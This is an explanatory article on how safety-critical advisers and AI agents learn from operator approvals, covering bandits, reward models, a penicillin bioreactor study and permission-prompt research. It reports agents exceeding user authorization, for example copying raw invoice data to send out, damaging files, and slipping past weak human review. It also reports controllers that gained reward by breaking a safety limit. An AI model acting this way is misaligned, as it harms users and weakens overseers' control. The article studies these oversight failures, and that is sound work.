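# Learning from operator approvals and corrections in safety-critical systems

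## How a system comes to learn from its operators

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action to an *operator*, the trained person who makes the decision and is responsible for it. Hospitals use such systems to warn about drug doses, chemical plants use them to suggest responses to alarms, and programmers use them to complete lines of code. Many systems keep an *approval log*, a stored sequence of situations, recommendations and operator responses. Some learn from this log, so past approvals and refusals change later recommendations. This is riskier in a plant or a hospital than in a text editor, because an operator can agree with a recommendation that later turns out to be dangerous.

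### One recommendation, followed through

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a reactor that makes a solvent gives off heat, and cooling water holds it near 180 °C. At night one operator watches the unit from a control room. A program called the adviser reads the plant's sensors and recommends a response whenever an alarm sounds. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, usually because a measurement has passed a set limit.

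At 02:10 the reactor reaches 186 °C, one degree over its limit. The adviser collects the temperature, the cooling-water flow, the valve positions and the last few minutes of each. These readings make up the situation, *x*. The adviser picks "open the cooling valve from 40 to 55 per cent" from a list of possible actions. This recommended action, *a*, appears on the screen beside the alarm. The operator checks the flow reading, agrees and presses "accept", which is the response, *y*. The program records the time, *x*, *a* and *y* in the approval log. Later an update procedure reads this entry and changes the adviser's settings so that opening the valve scores slightly higher in situations like *x*. The adviser is then slightly more likely to recommend opening the valve the next time the temperature climbs while the flow is low.

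The operator could have responded in other ways:

| Response *y* | What the operator does | What the log receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Presses "accept"; the valve opens to 55 per cent | An approval of *a* |
| Edit | Changes 55 to 70 per cent and confirms | A correction: the operator's own action, stored beside *a* |
| Override | Dismisses the recommendation | An override, perhaps with a reason |
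| Ignore | Leaves the recommendation on the screen | Nothing, or whatever the designers chose to make silence mean |

An operator who dismisses the recommendation and then works the valve by hand has also supplied a correction, if the software links the two events. A lack of response is harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that records a rejection if the programmer does not press the accept key within ten seconds. In a control room, the same silence may mean that the operator is phoning a technician to ask whether the valve is stuck.

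The log never records *V(x,a)*, the true value of carrying out action *a* in situation *x*. This value measures how well things turn out, counting lost product, wear on the equipment and any chance of a fire. Designers want an adviser that picks the action with the highest *V(x,a)*, but they only have *y*.

### Reinforcement learning and bandits

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which software gets better at decisions by making them and receiving a score. The decision-making software is the agent, whatever it acts on is the environment, and its rule for choosing actions is the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the agent observes the state of the environment, selects an action and receives a number, the reward, after which the environment moves to a new state. The agent's goal, according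 to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Opening the cooling valve, for example, may lose some product now but prevent a shutdown in an hour, and a method that adds up rewards over the whole hour can learn to accept the small loss.

A contextual bandit is the same problem with only one step. Like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", the agent learns only the reward for the action it chose. "Contextual" means that it sees a description of the situation before choosing. Its action doesn't affect which situation comes next, so it needs only an estimate of *Q(x,a)*, the average reward for action *a* in situation *x*. Suppose the adviser earns 1 for each acceptance and 0 otherwise. In situations like *x*, it has recommended opening the valve 40 times, with 30 acceptances, and cutting the feed 10 times,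 with 9. The estimates are 0.75 and 0.9, but the second is based on only ten trials, and the adviser can make it more reliable only by recommending that action more often. Trying actions to learn more about their rewards is called exploration. Gazi and colleagues point out that the risk of harming people, burdening them or driving them away limits how much a system can explore.

The bandit model is only an approximation in a plant, because opening a valve now changes the temperature five minutes later. But it makes it easy to see that when acceptance is the reward, *Q(x,a)* is the probability that the operator accepts, and nothing in the calculation ties that probability to *V(x,a)*.

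### Locked, periodic and online updating

A locked system gives the same output for the same input until its makers release a new version. It may keep a log of approvals, but the log doesn't affect its output between releases. A system trained with reinforcement learning can still be locked. Gazi and colleagues discuss the example of a program that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation, and its developers then deployed it as a fixed controller.

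Under periodic retraining, engineers take the log every few months, train a candidate version on it, test the candidate and install it. The system is locked between releases. Online adaptation changes the system's behaviour during use, based on the data that use produces. In its purest form, each response changes the settings before the next alarm sounds. Medical regulators similarly distinguish between "locked" and "adaptive" systems.

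The fastest public examples come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its completion tool handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes one and a half to two hours, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that new versions of Composer, the company's coding agent, are released as often as every five hours, after passing automatic tests. Both tools are updated through a rapid series of fixed versions, so there is no sharp line between periodic and online updating. The interval between versions matters for safety mostly because it determines whether anyone has time to examine a version before operators rely on it.

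A plant produces too few alarms for a system to learn from them at Cursor's pace. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guideline of at most one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or 144 a day. At that rate, an operator's console would take about 7,600 years to produce as many alarms as Cursor's tool receives requests in a day.

### What makes a setting safety-critical

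A bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's attention, and Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. At the reactor, a bad recommendation can do far more harm, and feedback takes longer to arrive. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, put the cost of a tank explosion at roughly $1 million. Suppose that an alarm sounds 1,000 times a year, that one time in 10,000 it precedes such an explosion, and that a $50 precaution prevents it. Taking the precaution every time costs $50,000 a year and saves $100,000 on average, so the adviser should always recommend it. But in about nine years out of ten, none of the alarms would precede an explosion, and the year's log would show 1,000 interruptions that turned out to be unnecessary. Based on that log, it would seem sensible for the operator to start dismissing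 the recommendation or for the adviser to learn to stop making it.

Other harm is discovered too late to appear in the log. For example, repeated overheating weakens a vessel, and an inspector finds the crack eighteen months later and records it in a maintenance file, but nobody connects it with a recommendation the system made at 02:10.

The recorded situation can also be wrong. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. An adviser connected to those instruments would have stored a false *x*, and an operator reading the same screen would have had little reason to object to advice based on it.

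### Why designers still want the operators' responses

Writing the rules by hand and locking them is difficult because much of what a good operator knows is hard to write down. Mietkiewicz and colleagues tried to model a plant from physical equations, but the work was so slow that, for one of their three test faults, they modelled only what that fault required instead of the whole process. They note that a looser model of the whole plant risks giving generic advice. Plants seldom automate recovery from safety alarms, because the possible causes vary so much, so operators intervene manually. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that control systems store these interventions but companies rarely analyse them.

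Sites also differ. A second plant may have the same reactor but an older valve that sticks, so its operators routinely open it further. An adviser locked at the first plant's settings would make the same mistake there every night, and someone would have to correct it each time. Gazi and colleagues point out that when a system works with people, those in a new deployment may not resemble those in the last, however much earlier data exists. Simulation is a poor substitute for real operators because, as Jackson and colleagues found with their coding agent, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

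If the adviser could learn which of its recommendations are noise, operators might keep reading the rest. Alarm systems show what can happen otherwise. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* lists as a principle that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response, but practice has often fallen well short. Investigators at an Esso site once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, about twelve a minute, and staff at Milford Haven faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion. OEDigital's *Cause for alarm*, an article in the offshore trade press, describes operators under such a load acknowledging alarms without looking at them. Hospital staff also dismiss many of the alerts they receive.

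This last reason is weaker than it looks, at least for plants. Nuisance alarms typically come from faulty instruments or from limits set too close to normal operation. The same article calls reducing them technically easy, though it takes sustained effort, and an engineer can move a badly placed limit without machine learning. The case for learning from operators is stronger where the right response depends on local details that no engineer has written down.

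### Reinforcement learning without approvals: a control-room experiment

Mietkiewicz and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a system for the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, but the system did not learn from approvals. Its upper layer is an expert model of the plant that detects a fault, predicts the next ten minutes and recommends the response with the best expected outcome. Because the model works in ranges, it can recommend only a range of values. For example, when the nitrogen supply to a methanol tank failed, it recommended switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent then narrowed this to 5.6. If the agent's figure had fallen outside the range, the screen would have shown only the range.

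The agent's reward was

r = −Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ*|

where mᵢ is a process measurement, such as the tank pressure, and mᵢ* is its target. The closer the plant stayed to its targets, the higher the reward. The agent's inputs included recent expert actions, but no part of the reward depended on whether anybody agreed with a recommendation. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, do describe the learning as "online", by which they mean that the agent learned by acting on the process and observing how it behaved.

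Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested the system on 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. In the nitrogen fault, volunteers with the system took an average of 107 seconds to switch the valve to manual, compared with 276 seconds for those without it. In the hardest scenario, the difference was not statistically significant. The aided group also did worse when asked during the task what the plant was doing, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance on the system. Experienced control-room operators might rely on the system more or less than these volunteers did.

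*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants had to click an "acknowledge" button to accept a suggestion but frequently overlooked this step. Many preferred the written procedures on the same screen, and some turned to the suggestions only when time ran short. If the developers had trained the agent on those clicks, a participant who followed the advice but forgot the button would have counted the same as one who never read it. *NPO* (2025) describes a data-centre system that does learn from operators, by adjusting a recommendation's score when they override it.

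## How approvals and overrides become updates

The program in *NPO* helps engineers decide whether to take a faulty link, server or switch out of a data-centre network or leave it running. It recommends a repair, and the engineer can "like" the recommendation or press a "red button" to override it. Simply accepting it also counts as a like. The program uses these responses to adjust a score for each scenario and to set the minimum score for showing a recommendation. Developers of language models often use another method, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between two options. These methods can all learn from an approval log, but each makes a different assumption about the operator.

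### Adjusting a score after each response

The program keeps a score *R*, between 0 and 1, for each scenario. The score stands for confidence in the recommended action. After each response, the program computes

new R = R + η(y − R)

where *y* is 1 for a like and 0 for an override. The learning rate, η, sets how far one response can move the score. If *R* is 0.6 and η is 0.1, a like raises the score to 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64, and an override lowers it to 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.54. The update is cheap, because it changes one number and leaves the rest of the model alone.

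At a score of 0.6, six likes and four overrides pull equally hard in opposite directions (6 × 0.04 = 4 × 0.06). More generally, if operators approve a recommendation with probability *p*, the average change in the score is

η[p(1 − R) − (1 − p)R] = η(p − R)

The average change in the score *R* is positive when *R* is below the approval rate *p* and negative when it is above, so the score tends to move towards *p*. Starting from 0.6 with an approval rate of 0.9, the average score is about 0.80 after ten responses and 0.86 after twenty. Each response still moves the score, so in the long run it varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Engineers can stop this variation by shrinking η over time, but then the score adjusts more slowly when the equipment changes.

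This calculation does not include the probability that the action is right. Suppose that restarting a switch is the right repair 60 per cent of the time. Engineers approve it 98 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong, because the screen gives them little to judge by. The approval rate is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 0.95, so the score rises to 0.95 for a repair that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The score reliably indicates correctness only if operators approve right recommendations and reject wrong ones, or if their mistakes cancel out.

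In its proof that the method works, *NPO* similarly assumes that errors in the feedback average out to zero and that the preference behind the feedback stays the same. Under those conditions, *R* approaches the average response. The proof also concludes that the gap between each response and the score shrinks to zero, which is true only if operators always respond in the same way. With an approval rate of 0.9 and a score of 0.9, the gap is 0.1 after a like and 0.9 after an override. The average gap stays at 0.18 however long the program learns.

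A fixed learning rate also makes older responses count for less. When η is 0.1, each new response removes a tenth of the remaining influence of every earlier one. If an engineer overrides a repair because it would cut off a backup link, only about an eighth of that override's effect remains after twenty more responses, even if all twenty are routine approvals given when the backup link was not at risk.

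Designers must also decide what to do when an engineer gives no verdict. The program treats a neutral response as 0.5 and a skipped recommendation as a value between 0.2 and 0.4. If busy engineers skip a recommendation every time and each skip counts as 0.3, its score falls towards 0.3, as if they had overridden it seven times out of ten. The program's separate measure of disagreement, the "alignment loss", assigns 0.5 to a neutral response and 0.2 to 0.4 to a skip. The score update therefore treats a skip as less favourable than a neutral response, while the alignment loss treats it as less disagreement.

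### Choosing what to show

A recommendation appears only if its score reaches a threshold. The program picks this threshold from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with a bandit method called Thompson sampling. For each threshold, it counts likes as successes and overrides as failures, then draws a random approval rate from the range that those counts make plausible. It uses the threshold with the highest draw. Draws for a threshold with few trials vary widely, so the program still tries it now and then.

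The following invented numbers show what this method can miss:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 100 | 30 |
| Accepted | 80 | 29 |
| Overridden | 20 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 97% |
| Serious faults averted | 10 | 3 |

With these counts, standard Thompson sampling picks 0.9 over 0.5 about 99 times in 100. The engineers then miss seven warnings of serious faults. The bandit has no data on how serious a fault is, and a recommendation hidden by the threshold counts as neither a success nor a failure. The recommendation's score also stops changing, because nobody can respond to it.

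In this example, the lower threshold prevents seven more serious faults but leads to 19 more overrides. It is the better choice if preventing one serious fault matters more than avoiding about three needless interruptions, as it almost certainly does in a data centre or a chemical plant. The higher threshold does spare operators some needless interruptions, which could lead them to ignore the other alerts.

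The result also depends on how designers turn responses into rewards. For Cursor's code-completion tool, Jackson and colleagues describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 25 per cent. This reward gives the lower threshold in the table 80 × 0.75 − 20 × 0.25 = 55 points and the higher one only 21.5. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for a suggestion's size. Its new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher, or about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions in total.

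Cursor's reward would still be a poor fit for a control room. If operators accept a certain warning only one time in five, showing it earns an average reward of −0.05, so the system learns to hide it, even if it is the only warning of a tank explosion. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software that offers help without being asked, makes the general point that rewarding acceptance favours moments when accepting is easy and can overlook people who would benefit.

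Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied the same trade-off in records from 535 programmers using GitHub Copilot, another code-completion tool. They trained a model to predict acceptance and estimated what would have happened if it had hidden the suggestions least likely to be accepted. In one setting, the filter hid 52.9 per cent of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent of those. The researchers estimated that acceptance would rise from 22.5 to 45.6 per cent, though they expected this to be too high. Their other figures imply a smaller rise. Of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225, and the filter would hide 529, including 46 of the accepted ones. Acceptance would then rise to 38 per cent (179 of the remaining 471), but programmers would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

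The researchers had wanted to use the time a suggestion saves. By their reasoning, a tool should hide a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is below

(time to check it + time to wait for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

Suppose that checking takes five seconds, waiting takes one, writing takes 40 and editing takes ten. The cut-off is then 6/30, or 20 per cent. If accepting the suggestion saved an hour, the cut-off would be below 0.2 per cent. By the same reasoning, a control room would set a very low cut-off for a warning about an explosion and a much higher one for a reminder about lubrication. The method depends on estimating these quantities, however, and Mozannar and colleagues could barely predict how long programmers would spend checking a suggestion, so they went back to predicting acceptance. Plant engineers may do better,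 because they often have estimates of what a fault would cost.

### Testing the data-centre program in simulation

*NPO* tested its methods in a simulation with hundreds of episodes. In each one, the program received a description of a situation, computed a score and chose a threshold. A synthetic model of what the operator wanted then supplied the "true" score. If the program's score was close to the true one, the simulated operator usually gave a like. A moderate gap usually led to a neutral response or a skip, and a large gap to an override.

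When overrides triggered retraining, the alignment loss fell consistently. The thresholds fluctuated at first, then settled at about 0.7 to 0.8, so the bandit did not move to the highest setting as it does in the invented example. One likely reason is that a high score received a like in the simulation only if the true score was also high. The bandit also learned from a smoothed measure of how well each episode went, which may have reduced the effect of raw likes and overrides.

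Versions of the program with parts removed did worse. Without learning, the alignment loss did not change. Random thresholds performed poorly on every measure, while a fixed threshold gave reasonable results but adapted badly. Retraining at fixed intervals, whether or not the loss had risen, wasted effort. The bandit's reward could improve without any improvement in the alignment loss, and both improved together only when overrides triggered retraining. The paper concludes that tuning thresholds for reward does not guarantee alignment.

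These results show that the program can recover a preference from noisy responses. They don't test biased approval, because the simulated operator's responses always depend on how close the program is to the truth. A real engineer may approve a wrong repair because the recommendation looks convincing, and the alignment loss would be zero. The paper acknowledges that poor feedback could reinforce bad behaviour, but argues that feedback in large data centres is trustworthy by default, since companies log each override with the engineer's identity and explanation and investigate failures. However, investigations usually start when something breaks, so they are less likely to catch the approval of an unnecessary repair that caused no outage.

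The paper also reports that over twelve months of real use, engineers pressed the red button 16 times, on less than 1 per cent of recommendations, and the average time to repair performance problems fell by a third. The faster repairs are evidence that the program is useful, but the low override rate could mean either that the recommendations are very good or that engineers rarely question them. Some of the safety also comes from a separate filter, which uses fixed rules that the program cannot change to remove forbidden actions before anyone sees them.

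*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper by one of the program's two developers, covers the case that the simulation left out. It considers two possible worlds that are identical except in a few hard situations, where the best action differs. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard, and that people's choices there are only five percentage points away from an even split. By Gaikwad's formula, no learning method can guarantee a loss below a fortieth of the value at stake with fewer than about 11,500 comparisons. If something flagged the hard situations in advance, about 740 comparisons would be enough, but it would take about 74,000 situations to find that many hard ones. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people's choices lean in opposite directions in the two worlds. If operators favour the same action in both, the logs look alike and no amount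 of data can distinguish the worlds.

### Reward models

A reward model is trained on human judgments to predict how highly a person would rate an output. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A neural network learned a score that explained the choices, and a reinforcement-learning agent then learned to maximise that score. People compared clips covering less than 1 per cent of the agent's activity, so the network had to supply the reward for the rest.

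The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers option *i* to option *j* as

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the options' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If opening the reactor's cooling valve has a score of 2 and cutting the feed has a score of 1, the model predicts that an operator will choose the valve 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of three points, the prediction is 95 per cent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

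loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A one-point gap in the right direction gives a loss of 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 1.31.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. This is a serious limitation in a plant, because the record looks the same whether an operator picked the better of two good actions or the less dangerous of two dangerous ones. Scores of 2 and 1 fit that record exactly as well as scores of −98 and −99.

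The formula also assumes that an operator has a stable underlying score for each action, with some random error added. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) specifies that this error follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The formula predicts almost no mistakes when one option is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people sometimes press the wrong button however easy the choice is. They assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 per cent. Neither version accounts for mistakes that operators share. If every operator on a shift trusts the same faulty gauge, the reward model learns their mistake as a preference.

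Some wrong assumptions about how people behave do more harm than others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes theoretical work on software that infers goals from people's behaviour. Methods that assume people always choose the best option can fail under any departure from that assumption, while methods that allow for random error of the Bradley–Terry kind can tolerate quite a range of departures. The survey also covers research on whether people act to get the job done or to teach the machine. Software that assumes people are teaching when they are just doing the job performs worse than software that makes the opposite mistake. An operator who dismisses an alarm at two in the morning is probably not trying to teach the software, so designers should be careful about treating the dismissal as instruction.

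An approval log rarely contains a choice between two recommendations, because the operator usually sees only one. Mozannar and colleagues suggest treating an acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion. If "no suggestion" has a score of 0, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(accept) = σ(r)

An approval rate of 0.9 then corresponds to a reward of about 2.2, and an approval rate of 0.5 to a reward of 0. The reward model has therefore learned the same approval rate that the data-centre program uses as its score, but on a different scale. Unlike that score, the model can make predictions for situations that nobody has rated. A correction provides a true comparison between the operator's action and the system's.

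### Keeping the new policy close to the old one

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy, normally the version they started with. They maximise

E[r(x,a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy, π, has moved from the reference policy, π_ref. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, which multiplies each action's probability under π_ref by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

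Suppose the old adviser recommends opening the valve 80 per cent of the time and cutting the feed 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores cutting the feed one point higher. The new adviser recommends cutting the feed 22 per cent of the time when β is 10, 40 per cent when β is 1, and 93 per cent when β is 0.25. The same operator judgments can therefore produce a slight adjustment or a nearly complete reversal, depending on the β that the developers choose.

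The penalty protects against sudden change and is most useful when the old policy was already safe. But it measures changes in probability, not how much harm an action could cause. If the reward model overrates a dangerous action, the penalty limits the shift towards that action but doesn't reverse it. The penalty can also preserve gaps in the old policy. If the old policy never recommended an emergency shutdown, that action has a probability of zero, and no reward can raise it.

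### A bioreactor tuned from an expert's preferences

*Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) applies reward models to a simulated reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. The controller adjusts how fast the microorganisms are fed to produce as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time. It must also keep their concentration, the biomass, below 3.7 moles per litre so that they have enough oxygen. The researchers started with a neural network trained to imitate a slower but better controller, and limited its training data so that it had room to improve.

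The researchers collected 2,133 preferences between pairs of ten-minute clips from the process. Some came from an expert, and others came from rules based on the expert's earlier choices. For example, the rules marked down any clip in which the biomass broke the limit. The expert decided less obvious cases, such as whether more penicillin now was better than more biomass, which would produce penicillin faster later. The researchers trained three neural networks on these preferences and used their average score as the reward for further training.

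The researchers compared this reward with a handwritten formula and with a hybrid of the two. They also varied the length of the clips and tried a "direct" method that trains the controller on the preferences without a reward model. They ran each controller for 150 steps from each of 100 starting points. The table lists the returns and limit violations of the three best controllers from each method, in the same order. A higher return means more penicillin and smoother feeding, but the return does not penalize limit violations.

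| Training signal | Average return | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|
| Slower controller, for comparison | 116.2 | 0 |
| Original network, before tuning | 96.4 | 3 |
| Preferences, 10-minute clips | 106.8, 106.5, 103.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Handwritten formula | 108.9, 105.8, 104.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid | 110.1, 104.3, 100.9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preferences, 5-minute clips | 101.7, 99.2, 94.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preferences, 20-minute clips | 101.4, 109.2, 111.5 | 0, 171, 283 |
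| Preferences, mixed lengths | 108.4, 108.3, 108.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Direct method, 10-minute clips | 112.2, 111.3, 109.7 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

Expert preferences clearly improved the original network, and with ten-minute clips they did so without violations. They may not have added much to the handwritten formula. Of the three rewards, the hybrid produced the best single controller, but its top three controllers scored slightly lower on average than the top three from either of the other rewards. These differences are small compared with the variation between starting points (standard deviation about 20).

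The length of the clips had a larger effect on safety. A clip counted as bad if it broke the limit even briefly or slightly, so a long clip gave the reward model little information about which moment broke the limit. Longer clips also showed how fast penicillin was building up, and the expert often preferred those with more biomass. Two of the three controllers trained on 20-minute clips earned high returns partly by going over the limit. Five-minute clips made the limit clearer but led to lower returns, while a mixture of lengths gave high returns without violations. Approval logs have a similar problem when an operator accepts or rejects a whole sequence of actions, because the response doesn't show which steps were good or bad.

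The direct method had the highest returns of any tuned controller, but its best version broke the limit in about 12 per cent of the 15,000 test steps. It settled at a biomass concentration just above 3.7, exceeding the limit by an average of only 0.016 moles per litre. Engineers could tolerate that if the limit included a safety margin, but not if the microorganisms began to run out of oxygen at 3.7. The expert's preferences don't show which is true. Engineers who know the answer can write the limit directly into the controller, as the data-centre program does with its fixed safety rules.

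## How much an approval tells the system

The methods in the previous section all treat an approval as evidence that a recommendation was good. The strength of that evidence depends on how often operators reject bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones. Doctors judge a blood test in the same way. If a test comes back negative for 97 per cent of healthy patients and 86 per cent of sick ones, a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient is healthy.

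Automation bias and approval fatigue weaken the evidence from approvals. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking, and approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that both affect people who supervise AI agents, and that weak supervision can feed back into the agents' training. They also note that people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own, as operators usually do.

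### An approval as a test result

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask a programmer for permission before it runs a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

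The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They weren't working on their own projects, and programmers may check commands more carefully when their own work is at risk. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because testers who click through 50 prompts in a session may be less careful to begin with. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

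Even so, these figures give a rough idea of what an approval is worth. Suppose that 1 per cent of recommendations are unsafe, and that operators reject 13.6 per cent of the unsafe ones and 3 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the results would be:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,603 | 297 | 9,900 |
| Share that is unsafe | 0.89% | 4.4% | 1% |

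An approval lowers the chance that a recommendation is unsafe only slightly, from 1 per cent to about 0.89 per cent. A rejection is more informative because it raises the chance to about 4.4 per cent, but about 96 in 100 rejected recommendations are still safe. If operators catch only 5 per cent of unsafe recommendations, as the testers did late in a session, the chance is 0.98 per cent after an approval and 1.7 per cent after a rejection. The 3 per cent used here is an approximation, because it is the rejection rate for all prompts in real use. The catch rate comes from different people in a test.

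Repeated approvals could add up to stronger evidence. Each independent approval of the same recommendation multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, so about twenty would cut a small risk to a tenth of its original size. Approvals are not independent if they all come from one tired operator, or from different operators who rely on the same faulty gauge.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates in the same people. Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens, which ranged from a short description of the action to a summary that linked it to the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. The last two columns of the table apply the measured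 error rates to a setting where 1 per cent of requests are unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Unsafe share of approvals | Unsafe share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.60% | 5.2% |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 0.48% | 5.4% |
| Instructions and full history | 67.5% | 12.5% | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| Linked summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.28% | 5.1% |

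The share of approvals that are unsafe is less than half as large with the linked summary as with the short description. Rejections are no more informative, because people who see more also reject more safe requests. The extra scrutiny raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the linked summary. The study was too small to establish that the linked summary is better than the full history. On average, half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and people who see one unsafe request in a hundred would probably catch a smaller share of them.

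### What the operator was asked

Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. A plan describes how the agent intends to do the whole job, and users often have opinions about that. They probably reject many plans because they want the job done another way, rather than because they think the plan is dangerous. When they approve a single command in the middle of a job, they may mean little more than "carry on". Approval rates can therefore differ widely for the same users and agent, depending on what the users are asked to approve.

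The prompt may also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

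Sometimes a request is dangerous because of earlier steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The user allows this kind of message, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request will probably approve it. A plant operator could make the same mistake by approving a higher feed rate without knowing that a colleague had reduced the cooling an hour earlier.

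Software can infer too much from an approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the company's automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the check had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. For instance, a request to tidy up proposed code does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

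Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, only 47.7 per cent said that they read the requests carefully, while 20.6 per cent said that they approved by default and 33.6 per cent that they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower. But 76.6 per cent said that they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, approvals of those requests are better evidence of what people want than approvals of routine ones.

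### Why doctors override alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software may warn about an allergy, the dose or a clash with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of the alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides, usually against patients' records and medical guidelines, judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of them appropriate. So overrides alone, even frequent ones, don't prove that the alerts were bad or that the doctors were careless.

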